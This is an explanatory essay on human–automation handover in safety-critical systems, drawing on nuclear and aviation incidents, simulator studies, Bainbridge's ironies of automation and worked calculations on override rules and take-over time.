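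This is strong evidence that people can combine prepared responses in a way that nobody had foreseen. But the flight had five pilots in the cockpit, three more than an A380 needs. A check captain was assessing de Crespigny, and Evans was supervising the check captain. The extra three could watch, go and look for damage, and question decisions while the other two flew. We can't tell from this flight whether a normal crew would have managed as well.

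The crew followed rules except in a few important cases, where they used knowledge-based reasoning. Flight Safety Foundation quotes the investigators' finding that the crew worked "in accordance with standard operating procedures and practices". The flight computers kept the damaged aircraft controllable throughout, and the checklists dealt with many faults correctly.

### Three rescues chosen as examples

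Lackman surveyed events for the Swedish regulator in which people had rescued a situation that automation had failed to handle. He looked through the regulator's publications and asked people who worked in training and in sharing operating experience for good examples, and ended up with three.

The most dramatic case happened at Vandellós 1, a gas-cooled reactor in Spain, on 19 October 1989. Blades broke off inside a turbine, and the vibration tore open oil pipes and a hydrogen-filled generator. The reactor shut down automatically, but the resulting fire melted the pipes that supplied compressed air to most of the plant's valves. Seawater poured in through a damaged coupling and then through doors that should have been closed. The water came within 10 centimetres of flooding the pumps that the reactor's cooling fans depended on, and temperatures came within 5 °C of the point at which all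 cooling could have failed.

The operators concentrated on keeping two of the four fans running. Each air-driven valve also had a handwheel, so workers could turn it on site. They drained the building overnight and restored the normal cooling system the next day. Yet for much of the night they did not know where the seawater was coming from, and the pumps feeding the leak kept running. The authorities found that the plant had lacked proper defence in depth, and it never restarted.

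At a Swiss plant in 1996, a grid disturbance left one of two reactors shut down and drawing electricity from the other. Managers decided to restart it with the automatic sequence. An operator who wasn't taking part realised that the sequence would briefly disconnect the link supplying the power, and stopped it. Lackman thinks it probably helped that he was watching from outside. If he had not intervened, the backup diesels would probably have started, so he prevented a worse disturbance but not necessarily an accident.

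Lackman's remaining case is Forsmark, where the voltage surge left two diesel generators disconnected. Operators connected them by hand after 22 minutes, recovered their instruments and had confirmed a stable shutdown 45 minutes into the event. Two of the four electrical subsystems kept working, and the core had enough cooling throughout. A later analysis found that the core would probably have melted if all four subsystems had lost power and nobody had intervened for eight hours.

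Only the Swiss case depended mainly on one person's insight. The crew at Forsmark relied on routines they had practised in a simulator, and workers at Vandellós used handwheels that a designer had provided. The survey therefore supports giving people the means to act by hand at least as much as it supports premise 3. Lackman recommends that people should always be able to intervene when automation fails, but accepts that some safety functions should remain outside their control.

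### What accident records leave out

Three cases chosen because people succeeded can't show how often people succeed. If crews improvise in 50 serious events and save the plant in 10, a researcher who asks for examples of rescues will collect the 10 successes and miss the 40 failures.

Accident files have the opposite bias, as Lackman and Söderlund point out. When an operator notices a drifting controller and corrects it, there is no incident to report. Suppose crews meet 1,000 small surprises and correct 980 before they cause an incident. Investigators study the other 20 and attribute 12 to crew error. The files then show human error in 60 per cent of cases, although crews handled 98 per cent of the surprises. People in the industry told Lackman and Söderlund many stories of such corrections, but the pair found hardly any written records. They suggested observing ordinary shifts instead,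 as airlines and air traffic services do.

Hindsight also affects how decisions are labelled. The Qantas crew chose not to move fuel, and the operators at Fukushima closed a condenser valve, both because they feared that damaged equipment would make the expected action dangerous. The Qantas decision counts as good judgement because the aircraft landed, while the Fukushima decision counts as an error. People usually discuss Air France 447, which crashed in 2009 after its airspeed readings failed and its crew lost control, as a case of pilot error rather than an attempt to improvise.

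The bigger gap is in the evidence about machines. Premise 3 compares people with machines, but nobody tried an automatic alternative in any of these events. The 1989 crash of United Airlines flight 232 is unusual because engineers later built an automatic alternative. A disc in the tail engine burst and disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots couldn't move the control surfaces. With help from an instructor who happened to be a passenger, they steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines. The aircraft broke up on landing at Sioux City, Iowa, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived. Pilots who tried to repeat the approach in a simulator couldn't land reliably.

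NASA then developed software that steered an aircraft with its engines alone, and in 1995 a test pilot used it to land an MD-11, a successor to the aircraft in the accident. The computer could adjust thrust more quickly and precisely than a person moving levers. So people were better at inventing the method, but once engineers knew what to build, a machine could carry it out better. Airlines never adopted the system, so a crew in the same trouble later would still have had to control the thrust by hand.

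### Crews facing surprises in simulators

Simulators avoid the selection problem because researchers can count every attempt. One of the most useful experiments for premise 3 is the International HRA Empirical Study, which tested methods of human reliability analysis at the Halden research centre in Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators faced two versions of a simulated burst in a steam generator tube. In the ordinary version, 13 of the 14 identified and isolated the damaged generator within the 20 minutes allowed.

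In the harder version, a steam line broke as well, and the radiation readings that normally reveal a burst tube were missing. Only 7 of the 14 crews finished within 25 minutes, and the slowest took about 45. With so few crews, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 77 per cent.

The researchers then added a fault much like those at Three Mile Island and Ginna. The relief valve that crews used to lower the pressure stayed partly open. For seven crews, the indicator correctly showed that it was open, and all seven ordered the backup valve closed within five minutes. For the other seven, the indicator wrongly showed the relief valve as closed, and none ordered the backup valve closed in that time. The crews were comparable, had the same training and faced the same valve fault, so nearly all of the difference in their responses came from what the indicator showed.

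Pilots also do worse when an emergency surprises them. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2017) had 20 airline pilots recover from a stall in a simulator, both with and without warning. When the stall was unexpected, the pilots had more trouble following the recovery technique they had learned. Stalls are a standard training exercise, so only the timing was a surprise.

These events were new to the crews but not to engineers, and none was truly unplanned, because an experimenter had to program each fault. If anything, they should have been easier than an event nobody had thought of, yet half the crews at Halden ran out of time on one of them. Simulator crews also know that nobody will die, and they may expect something to go wrong because that is why they are there. Neither the Halden study nor the stall experiment gave the same fault to an automatic system, so they can't show whether people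 cope better than automation.

### Can machines handle faults they have never met?

The human side of the original Fitts list has been shrinking for decades. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering students and 2,948 people online, from 103 countries, whether humans or machines were better at each of its 11 items. Respondents favoured machines for detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which Fitts had assigned to people. Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, likewise calls the list well out of date. The survey recorded opinions more than a decade ago and didn't measure performance.

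To challenge premise 3, an AI system would have to control a reactor or an aircraft through a fault that neither its training data nor its procedures covered. Routine control wouldn't be enough, no matter how accurate it was.

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to choose control rod movements that would bring a simulated reactor to a requested power. They counted a run as a success if the final power was within 1 per cent of the target. The model succeeded in 6 per cent of runs when trained on 1,000 examples and in 92 per cent when trained on 100,000. After further adaptation, it succeeded in more than 94 per cent of runs on a second, simpler reactor simulator.

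These results are for normal operation, on a task with a single step. The researchers say they have not yet dealt with abnormal conditions or faulty sensors, and they present the model as one component behind other layers of checking. More training also narrowed the model's behaviour. Its training examples covered four types of rod movement in balanced numbers, but the trained model used the simplest type, moving a single group of rods, in about 95 per cent of runs. That is sensible if the simplest method is the most reliable. But if that group of rods jammed, the model would need a method it rarely used, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would switch to one.

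So the experiment neither supports nor refutes premise 3. It was also run in a simulator, while the evidence from Fukushima, Vandellós and flight 32 comes from real plants and aircraft, with smoke, broken cables and missing readings. A model running on a computer in the plant would have been as useless as the other automation at Daiichi's Unit 1 unless it had its own power and working sensors. Even then, it could not have done physical work such as carrying a car battery up the stairs.

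A fair comparison would give crews and machines the same faults, readings and controls, and would keep the faults secret from the instructors and the people training the machine. It would also have to be much larger than the Halden study. If crews handled 50 per cent of the faults and a machine handled 70 per cent, researchers would need about 93 independent trials of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Machine trials are easy to repeat, but most countries could not spare 93 licensed crews. Each fault would be new only for the first test, because instructors could then teach it to crews and engineers could add it to the training data.

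## Can control pass to a person in time?

Premise 4 is that control can pass to a person in time and that the person can still act. Either condition can fail without the other. An operator with plenty of time may no longer know how to run the plant by hand, and a highly skilled operator may have only seconds. The best-known argument against the premise is in a short paper by Lisanne Bainbridge.

### Bainbridge's ironies

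*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates every task they know how to specify and leaves the rest to the operator, as in Kovesdi's "leftover problem". The operator also has to watch the automation and take over if it goes wrong.

Taking over requires practised skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Inexperienced operators overshoot, correct too far and overshoot again. Because this skill fades without use, an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. If the readings start to swing after they take over, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have overcorrected. They also need more skill than usual, because something has probably already gone wrong by the time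 they take over.

Operators' knowledge of how the plant works also fades. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience.

Even an expert in regular practice needs to know what the plant is doing now, what that implies and where it is heading. Researchers now call this knowledge situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to prepare this way.

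Watching the automation does little to keep a person ready to take over. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even motivated people can't keep watching a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Operators also can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if it works faster than they do and uses more data than they can.

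She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

Bainbridge assembled this argument from other people's studies and didn't test it herself. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited her by late 2016, which shows her influence but not that she was right. Strauch also describes an experiment by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel that supports one step of the argument. People who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored automation doing the same job.

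### Her remedies, and a wider irony

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a failure develops. If shutting down was simple and cheap, she wanted it to be automatic. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought designers needed reliable automation whatever it cost. If they couldn't provide it and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. If a process could safely wait several minutes while operators worked out what was happening, they could shut it down by hand. For failures that develop at speeds between these two, operators might gain time with a few responses they had practised until they could do them without thinking.

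In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge suggested that operators keep up their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that was unthinkable, by practising in a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence.

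She also wanted automation to fail obviously. A controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks slowly, automation may keep the level steady by opening the inlet valve further. The operator sees a normal level until the valve is fully open, and then has to take over with no reserve left. Her advice differs from the IAEA group's advice to make systems fail gradually, though a designer could do both by announcing the fault early and withdrawing the automation slowly.

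In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's idea to the discipline that studies people at work. They argue that human factors specialists use training, procedures, design and automation to make people's behaviour more uniform, even though systems work only because people vary what they do. Workers have to adapt because the real job differs from the one designers imagined. For example, anaesthetic teams had to reconfigure a new monitoring display before every operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure, and they came to call the reconfigured display the "normal" screen.

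This adds a problem for premise 4. An organisation that rewards operators for following procedures exactly may discourage the adaptability it will later need from them. Hollnagel and Dekker describe the imagined worker as "compliant for the most part but creative when necessary". But they don't estimate how often variation helps or harms, and pilots who make wrong control inputs are also departing from what designers expected.

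### Time required and time available

A handover has four steps: noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing it, deciding what to do and acting. These steps take a total time *R*, and serious harm becomes unavoidable after a time *A*. The handover fails if *R* is greater than *A*, so the fraction of handovers that succeed, *h* in the earlier calculation, is the probability that *R* is no greater than *A*.

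Comparing typical values of *R* and *A* can be misleading because both vary. Suppose the median crew needs 25 minutes and about two-thirds of crews need between 18 and 35. This roughly fits the Halden crews who faced a burst steam generator tube without the usual radiation readings. Suppose also, using invented figures for *A*, that the median accident allows 40 minutes and about two-thirds allow between 27 and 60.

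Assume that both times are independent and follow lognormal distributions, which means that their logarithms follow bell curves and a few times are much longer than the rest. The logarithms then have standard deviations of about 0.336 for *R* and 0.405 for *A*, and the chance of failure is

1 − Φ( ln(40/25) ÷ √(0.336² + 0.405²) ) = 1 − Φ(0.89) ≈ 0.19,

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Almost one handover in five fails, even though the median crew seems to have 15 minutes to spare. If every accident allowed exactly 40 minutes, the figure would be about 8 per cent.

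If a better display cut the median crew's time to 15 minutes and the relative spread stayed the same, the share of handovers that fail would drop from 19 to about 3 per cent. The 19 per cent figure assumes that *R* and *A* are independent, which is probably wrong, since a severe accident may be both harder to understand and quicker to cause damage. With a correlation of −0.5 between their logarithms, the failure rate would rise to 23 per cent.

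The model also assumes that the crew eventually diagnoses the problem correctly and that its actions don't change the time available, but neither was true on Air France flight 447.

### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. At about 2:00 Universal Time the captain left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots remained at the controls. The account that follows comes from the final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau.

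| Time | Since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 s | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. The copilot in the right seat takes control and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:16 | 11 s | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 2:10:36 | 31 s | The speed on the left display becomes valid again. |
| 2:10:51 | 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The flying copilot selects maximum thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
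| About 2:11:42 | 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. Within seconds the speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops. |
| About 2:12:17 | 2 min 12 s | The flying copilot pushes the nose down. The speeds become valid again and the stall warning returns. |
| 2:14:28 | 4 min 23 s | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea. |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Pilots usually recover by lowering the nose. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the investigators' conclusion that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode without stall protection, so the pilots lost that protection just as they had to start flying by hand.

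The copilots noticed the original fault quickly, and one of them named it after 11 seconds, but the flying copilot had already acted by then. In cruise, holding roughly the existing nose angle and thrust would have kept the aircraft flying safely until the probes cleared. Instead, the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and slowed down, which turned a temporary loss of speed readings into a stall. The other copilot told him several times to descend, and he briefly lowered the nose, but the aircraft kept climbing.

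The crew then had more than three and a half minutes between the start of the continuous stall warning and the impact, although they would have had to recover well before the end. Flying's *The Final Chapter* reports that they failed to diagnose the stall. The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the computers treated readings at very low measured speeds as invalid. When the copilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned, so a pilot who judged his actions by the alarm would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

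In the time model, *R* had no upper limit because the crew never finished diagnosing the problem. A clear indication that the aircraft was stalled might have saved them, though an extra minute might not have.

The accident partly supports Bainbridge's argument. Both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, but investigators found that neither had practised the procedure by hand at high altitude. The investigators also examined 13 other cases in which A330s or closely related A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise, and none of those crews lost control. A successful handover was therefore possible after this fault, and flight 447 doesn't show how often handovers fail.

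In an accident near Amsterdam three months earlier, the crew didn't notice the problem in time. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) describes how one of a Boeing 737's two radar altimeters failed as the aircraft approached the airport. The crew knew about the fault but didn't realise that the automatic thrust control was using the bad readings. It reduced thrust too far, and the display used the same label for this behaviour as for the one the crew expected. The aircraft stalled and crashed. Unlike on flight 447, where the automation withdrew abruptly, the automation at Amsterdam kept working, and the crew had no clear signal that they needed to take over.

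### Which skills fade?

Stephen Casner and colleagues tested Bainbridge's claims about skill in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their performance, and asked what they were thinking about as they flew.

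The pilots, even those who said they seldom practised, had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and fly by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who let their thoughts wander during automated flight tended to do worse at these tasks.

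Bainbridge may therefore have been too pessimistic about manual skill but right about knowledge. The study measured each pilot at only one point in their career, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost. Manual skill may also last longer in people who learned it thoroughly before they began to rely on automation, which fits her worry about later generations. But if pilots mainly lose the ability to diagnose problems, flying more landings by hand won't be enough to fix that.

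### Drivers who have to take over

Experiments on automated driving provide the most data on how long people take to regain control. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). The average take-over time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent or when a sound or vibration alerted them, and later when holding a device such as a phone.

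Drivers responded faster if they had already taken over from the automation in the same experiment. A real emergency is usually a driver's first, so averages that include repeated trials probably understate how long drivers need. Response times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so the slowest drivers may need much longer than the average.

International rules for automated lane-keeping normally give drivers at least 10 seconds after a request to take over before the car begins to stop itself. That is almost four times the average take-over time, but take-over time usually measures how soon a driver first steers, brakes or switches off the automation, not how soon they are driving well. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. Ten seconds may therefore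 be enough time to take the wheel but too little to deal with the hazard ahead.

Automation can reduce or improve drivers' awareness of the road. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier studies, found that awareness got worse when drivers did other things, but could be better than in manual driving if they were motivated or instructed to look for objects around them. Findings on mental workload in partially automated cars conflict. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, note that some researchers found unsuitable levels while others found levels similar to manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

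These results transfer poorly to a control room. Drivers usually work alone, must respond within seconds and already know how to steer around an obstacle. Reactor operators have colleagues, procedures and often many minutes to respond, but they face a much harder diagnosis. In both settings, a person who has stopped following events needs time to catch up before they can use their skills.

### Does more automation make recovery worse?

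If Bainbridge was right, the more a machine had been doing, the less well people should recover when it breaks down. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe this as the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that the higher trees are, the harder they fall. They predict that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the machine works, but worsens performance when it fails.

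Most of them had tested this prediction in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by how much the automation did, counting a higher level or a later stage as more. They then ranked the results and measured how well the two rankings matched using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if there is no overall tendency either way.

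| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The improvement in routine performance is well supported, but the evidence about breakdowns is weaker. Only nine experiments measured how well people performed manually after a breakdown, and five of them showed the predicted decline. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction, and obtained a *p*-value of 0.031. A two-tailed test would give about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The *p*-values for workload and awareness were close to the threshold even with one-tailed tests.

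Tau also doesn't measure the size of the harm. If more automation lengthened recovery from 10 to 11 seconds in one experiment and from 10 to 60 in another, and both differences were statistically significant, both experiments would score −1, although only the second difference would matter much to a designer. Differences too small or too uncertain to be significant counted as ties.

Six experiments compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also helps choose the action. Only two of them measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three people ran both. Performance was worse when the automation had helped choose the action, with a correlation of −0.90, but two experiments from the same team make that figure much less secure than it looks. The researchers concluded that people should stay involved in choosing actions wherever taking over by hand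 is a serious concern. It is still plausible that this involvement helps, since people remember a choice better when they made it themselves.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, argue that results from students with a few hours' training are weak evidence about complex professional work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they looked separately at the other four experiments. Only one of those, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect of the degree of automation. The meta-analysis therefore contained almost no evidence about whether professionals recover worse from a breakdown when more of the work is automated.

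*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a test in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant. A computerised procedure system helped the crews test pressure-relief equipment, and the researchers compared manual work with three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, contrary to the prediction that it would fall. The researchers also did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance during a failure. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

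Wickens and colleagues objected mainly that the experiment used the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computerised procedures kept working, and automation that helps crews manage faults should help with such a failure. They argued that a test of the lumberjack effect required the procedure system itself to stop working or give wrong advice. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether automation had improved crews' routine work but worsened their recovery from failures.

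They also disputed the measure of awareness, because the researchers had asked operators which plant readings were most important at a given moment, not what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. In their own ratings, the crews reported more problems with being out of the loop as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because measured performance had not declined.

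Finally, each condition had only eight crews. A comparison of eight crews, each working under both conditions, has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences. Smaller but still important effects could easily go unnoticed. The researchers might therefore have missed a decline in performance, but low statistical power doesn't explain the significant rise in awareness. How to interpret that rise depends on whether their questions measured awareness or general knowledge of the plant.

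A railway signalling study, *Impact of Automation* by Balfe and colleagues, also had favourable results. People reported less workload at higher levels of automation, both in normal running and during traffic disruptions, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level. But as in the nuclear study, these disruptions were not failures of the automation.

The dispute continued in 2024, when Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification of the ways automation can fail. One commentator replied that their experiment was too limited to refute the lumberjack effect. Another recommended Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly data support the absence of an effect, rather than only fail to detect one.

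The disagreement about failures matters more to premise 4 than the name of the effect does. Conditions for a handover are best when the plant has failed but the automation still works and helps the crew understand what happened. The nuclear experiment suggests that professionals can manage such a handover even with a high degree of automation. The Byron crew succeeded even though the automation had missed the fault. At Amsterdam, the automation kept acting on false readings, and the crew noticed too late. Neither the nuclear experiment nor the 2014 meta-analysis, which measured recovery from complete breakdowns, shows how often professionals would catch errors made by automation that keeps running.

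## Systems in which people and automation share control

Some designers try to avoid sudden handovers by having people and automation share control throughout, so that an emergency only changes how much each does. These designs differ most in what happens when the person doesn't respond.

### Consent, exception and silence

| Design | Who starts an action | Who can stop it | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
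| Management by consent | The person, by approving the automation's proposal | The person, by withholding approval | Nothing happens |
| Management by exception | The automation | The person, by objecting in time | The action goes ahead |
| Adaptable automation | Whoever has the task, as the person has chosen | The person, by changing who has the task | The division of work stays as it is |
| Adaptive automation | Whoever has the task, as the system has chosen | The person, if designers provide an override | The system may take over more of the work |

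Management by consent suits actions that can wait. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the NRC, describes an example from a 2016 visit to NuScale, a US company that designs small reactors. NuScale's planned automation monitors the concentration of boron in the cooling water. Boron absorbs neutrons and so slows the chain reaction. If the concentration needs correcting, the automation recommends a change, and the operator can accept, modify or reject it. If the operator is busy, the concentration stays slightly wrong for a while. Requiring consent for an emergency shutdown would be dangerous, because a distracted operator would prevent the shutdown.

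Under management by exception, the automation acts unless a person objects, even though that person may still be working out what is happening. In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2001), the most automated version of a fault-management system gave students 45 seconds to object before it carried out its plan. The system failed in 10 per cent of trials. Students coped less well with these failures if the system had been recommending or carrying out repairs than if it had only guided their search for the fault.

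People can consent to a system's proposal without checking it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2008) had students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with automated help that was sometimes wrong. O'Hara and Higgins report that the students followed wrong advice about half of the time. The rate was about the same whether the system only diagnosed the fault or also carried out the repair once they approved it.

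### Changing the division of work during operation

General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has an adaptable system for normal operation. Operators can do everything by hand, work by hand with guidance from the system, or let the system carry out the steps. It can't change safety systems, and it switches itself to manual if the reactor or turbine trips. Separate protection systems then handle the urgent safety actions, but the operators have to take over the rest of the work when they are busiest.

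An adaptive system changes the division of work on its own. The trigger may be an event in the plant, a drop in the operator's performance, or a physical sign of overload, such as a change in brain activity. An overloaded operator then doesn't have to ask for help, but the change may surprise them. O'Hara and Higgins, who call a system "adaptive" whether the system or the operator makes the change, found few examples in nuclear plants, and operators controlled the changes in most of them. NuScale planned two exceptions. After a reactor tripped, the system would automatically silence its alarms so that operators could concentrate on the important ones. During a disturbance, the large overview display would rearrange itself to show information about that event.

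Many experiments on adaptive automation compare it with no automation at all, so any benefit might come from the help rather than its timing. Sebok and colleagues (2003) avoided this problem. Students steered a moving marker on a screen, and one group got automated help when brain recordings showed that their workload was rising. A second group got help on the same schedule as the first, regardless of their own workload, and a third got it at random. The first group steered best and reported the lowest workload, which is good evidence that timing matters, at least for a simple task.

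There is much less evidence about what happens when the automation fails. O'Hara and Higgins found only one study that tested whether adaptive automation helps people detect a failure. Participants in a flight simulation became about 66 per cent better at detecting a failure of the automatic engine monitoring after a period of monitoring the engines by hand. But one of the two groups given these periods had them on a fixed schedule, so practice may have helped more than adaptation did. The participants were not professional pilots.

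Designers also have to decide when to transfer a task. Suppose a system takes over a task when the operator's score falls below 70 and gives it back when the score rises above 70. An operator whose score hovers around 70 will keep losing and regaining the task. Designers can prevent this by returning the task only at 80, or by waiting until the score has stayed above or below 70 for a minute, but waiting also delays help to the operator.

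A more serious difficulty in unplanned events is that the system needs a standard for judging the operator. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan (2012) distinguish two operator errors that automation can look for, failing to do something necessary and doing something inappropriate. They suggest that people more readily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that blocks what they want to do. But the machine can recognise either error only if someone has specified the correct response. The crew of Qantas flight 32 deliberately skipped a checklist step that would have moved fuel into a leaking tank. An adaptive system might have counted that as an omission and moved the fuel itself.

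### What the review guidance leaves out

NRC staff use NUREG-0700, a guide to reviewing displays and controls, as well as NUREG-0711. In *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes tested whether these guides would be enough to review an adaptive system. The NRC's *Research Information Letters* page dates their report to January 2022.

| Part of the review | What the guides cover | What is missing |
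|---|---|---|
| Allocating functions | Whether the work suits human strengths | Roles that change during operation |
| The divisions of work available | A preference for defining them in advance | How many there should be, and how long each should last |
| Triggers | A general warning to design them carefully | Which triggers suit which system, and where to set them |
| Displays and controls | Showing who is doing what, and announcing changes | How operators override a change that the system started |
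| Testing | General methods for measuring crew performance | Teamwork with the automation, and loss of skill |

In the meantime, reviewers can adapt existing criteria and require the applicant to test the finished control room with crews. This is reasonable if the tests include adaptive changes that come at the wrong moment. In December 2025, NRC staff still cited these gaps as a reason to update the agency's methods in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*.

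### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

Aircraft makers have made different choices about when pilots can override automation. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. Airbus's computer-controlled airliners normally keep pilots inside it. The computers prevent the wings from reaching the angle at which they stall and the load from exceeding 2.5 times gravity, however hard the pilot pulls. On the Boeing 777 and 787, the controls become heavier near the limits, but a pilot who uses enough force can go past them.

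The case for fixed limits is strongest when a pilot has to act at once. With such limits, a pilot about to hit a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the steepest climb the aircraft can safely make. Without them, the pilot would have to judge by feel, within seconds, how hard to pull without stalling.

The argument for limits that pilots can override is that damaging an aircraft is sometimes better than losing it. Airliners must withstand one and a half times their limit load, so one with a limit load of 2.5 times gravity should survive 3.75 times gravity. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet above the Pacific. The crew pulled out at about five times gravity and landed the damaged aircraft in San Francisco. Fixed limits might have prevented that recovery, although they might also have kept the aircraft from rolling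 over in the first place.

Fixed limits are most dangerous when the sensors are wrong. In October 2008, false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow made the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 push its nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. In November 2014, two of the three angle sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in similar positions as the aircraft climbed out of Bilbao. The computers accepted the two that agreed and rejected the working one. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent, and they had to keep pulling back on the sidestick until they switched off some of the equipment supplying the data. Pilots can therefore override even a fixed limit, but only if they know which equipment to disable.

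O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment in which Makoto Itoh and Inagaki (2014) compared similar designs for cars. When a driver began to steer into a passing vehicle, one system gave a warning, another stiffened the steering wheel, and a third took over the steering. The third was best at avoiding collisions, while the stiff wheel did about as well as the warning. Drivers accepted all three but liked the third least. The experiment didn't test what drivers would do if the car swerved to avoid a vehicle that wasn't there.

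### When overriding helps

The value of an override depends on how often the automation is wrong. Suppose that operators override 80 per cent of wrong actions and 2 per cent of right ones. If the automation is wrong in a fraction *p* of demands, the share of overrides that are justified is

0.8*p* ÷ (0.8*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)).

The table applies this to 100,000 demands.

| | Automation wrong in 0.1% | Automation wrong in 30% |
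|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions overridden | 80 | 24,000 |
| Right actions overridden | 1,998 | 1,400 |
| Share of overrides that are justified | 4% | 94% |

The operators are equally skilled in both columns. The more reliable automation is right so often that operators wrongly override it more times than they catch its errors, even though they rarely misjudge a correct action. Investigators who looked only at the overrides would think the operators were reckless in the plant with the more reliable automation and excellent in the other.

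The harm that each mistake does also matters. When automation is wrong in 0.1 per cent of demands, letting operators override it reduces total harm only if leaving a wrong action in place does at least 25 times as much harm as stopping a right one. Designers have good reason not to let operators cancel a reactor shutdown, because a needless shutdown costs money, while cancelling a necessary one could melt the core. The balance was different on the 737 MAX, because repeated wrong actions by the automation could destroy the aircraft and pilots could fly safely without it.

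Real systems face both ordinary and unusual events. Suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 demands arise in ordinary events, where the automation is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, and the other 1,000 arise in unusual events, where it is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The table compares four override rules, with both kinds of mistake weighted equally.

| Rule | Wrong actions left in place | Right actions stopped | Total mistakes |
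|---|---|---|---|
| Never override | 399 | 0 | 399 |
| Override whenever the automation seems wrong | 80 | 1,992 | 2,072 |
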